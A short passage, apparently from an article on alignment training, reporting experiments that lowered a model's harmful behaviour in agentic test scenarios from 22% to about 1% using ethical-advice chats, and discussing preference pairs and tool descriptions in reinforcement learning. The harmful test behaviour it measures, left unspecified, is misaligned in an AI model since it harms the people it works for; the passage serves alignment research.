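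The researchers first used SFT to train an experimental model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and showed the AI behaving well. Harmful behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They reduced it to about 1% with a much smaller set of chats in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. These chats were quite unlike the tests, since they involved no tool use and left the decision to the user. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a final step that rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, harmful behaviour stayed at 19%.

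The researchers attribute the result to answers that explain why one action is better than another. A preference pair could target this directly by contrasting a well-reasoned answer with one that makes the same choice without explaining it. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat requests during reinforcement learning also helped, even though the tools were useless for those requests. Developers could easily try the same with existing safety pairs. Others build their comparisons from agent tasks. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), for example, uses a model judge to compare agents' attempts in pairs.
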